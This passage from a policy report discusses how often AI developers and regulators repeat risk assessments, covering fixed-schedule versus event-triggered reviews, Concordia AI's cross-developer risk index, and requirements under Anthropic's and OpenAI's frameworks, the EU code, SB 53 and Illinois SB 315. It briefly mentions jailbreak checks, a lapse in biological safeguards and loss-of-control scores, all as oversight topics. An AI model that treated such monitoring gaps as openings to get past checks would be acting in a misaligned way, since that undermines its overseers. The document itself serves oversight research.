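The simplest way to keep a one-off assessment up to date is to repeat it on fixed dates. As early as 2023, researchers proposed light reassessments every three months. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has kept to a fixed schedule, and the developer can't avoid a test by claiming nothing important has changed. If a change happens at a random time, the average wait for the next test is six weeks with quarterly tests and six months with annual ones.

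Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe didn't agree on how often to update risk models. They generally agreed that important new evidence should lead to an update, and that fixed dates alone were not enough. Such evidence could include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result or the failure of a central assumption. With only a fixed schedule, assessors might wait too long when conditions change quickly and waste effort when little has happened.

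To decide when to repeat an assessment, assessors need to know which evidence matters. The workshop's participants suggested recording every assumption in a risk model, along with the evidence for it and the assessors' confidence in it. Assessors could then use threat intelligence, incident databases and usage logs to find assumptions that no longer hold. For example, if they assumed that only experts could use a model to attack a company, one confirmed attack by a novice using the model would be a reason to repeat the assessment.

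Assessors can't respond to events that nobody notices, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards on its contractors' platforms. Quarterly test requests through every access route would have revealed the gap within three months.

Scheduled tests and event-based updates therefore work best together. Suppose monitoring detects 80% of important changes, with an average delay of one week, and the next scheduled test detects the other 20%. With quarterly tests, the average delay across all changes is about 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 months. With annual tests it is 1.4 months, and without scheduled tests nobody would find the remaining 20%.

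Continuous testing, which Clymer and colleagues prefer for safeguards, shortens the delay further but costs more. It makes most sense when a test is cheap and the risk can change in days, as with checks of whether known jailbreaks work. Trials with human participants may take months to organise and complete, so assessors can't run them after every update.

Even regular testing does not produce a forecast by itself. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest score on its risk index had risen by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

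Because Concordia AI puts many developers' models through common tests, it can show differences that separate company reports would not. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk, while the scores of DeepSeek's models rose early and then fell in three of the four fields. But the highest score so far can never go down, even if every new model is safer than the last. Comparing each new model with earlier ones also doesn't show how the risk from one model changes after its release. Forecasters could use this series of one-off results to estimate a trend if they also said how far they expected it to continue.

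### What companies promise and laws require

Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reports are due every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*. The February and August 2026 reports were about six months apart. If the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest models grew at AISI's February rate, conclusions about that ability would have needed a margin of about 2.4 times to hold until the next report.

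Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of these reports, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a section on how such reviews work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. A report every six months covers only one point in time unless Anthropic also states what it expects to happen before the next one.

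OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages in a model's development: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. These reviews can reveal a danger before the public has access, and even before the company's own staff and servers are exposed, when a review on release day would be too late. But external deployment is the last stage, so once the public is using the model, OpenAI has to rely on monitoring, incidents or scheduled tests to prompt another review.

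The EU's rules cover risk assessment both before and after a model's release. The safety chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Following it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* explains. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code calls for light evaluations at suitable points in development, a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, reports that developers have to repeat the risk assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are doubts about their safety framework or whether they are following it.

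The code also requires safety margins that allow for changes after the assessment, and it requires developers to estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. That estimate is a forecast of capability, and it doesn't require them to predict how many attacks will follow or how much damage those attacks will do.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. Jackson and colleagues summarise these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must do this mainly when they release a new or substantially changed model, and large developers must also review their safety frameworks every year. These rules require up-to-date assessments, but they don't require developers to forecast how the risk from a released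 model will change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. The company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader comparing two of OpenAI's assessments should check which definition each one uses.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. These can't replace testing by the developer, because a risk can double in less than five months. An auditor could still compare last year's margin with what has happened since, and check whether the developer retested when its own rules required it.
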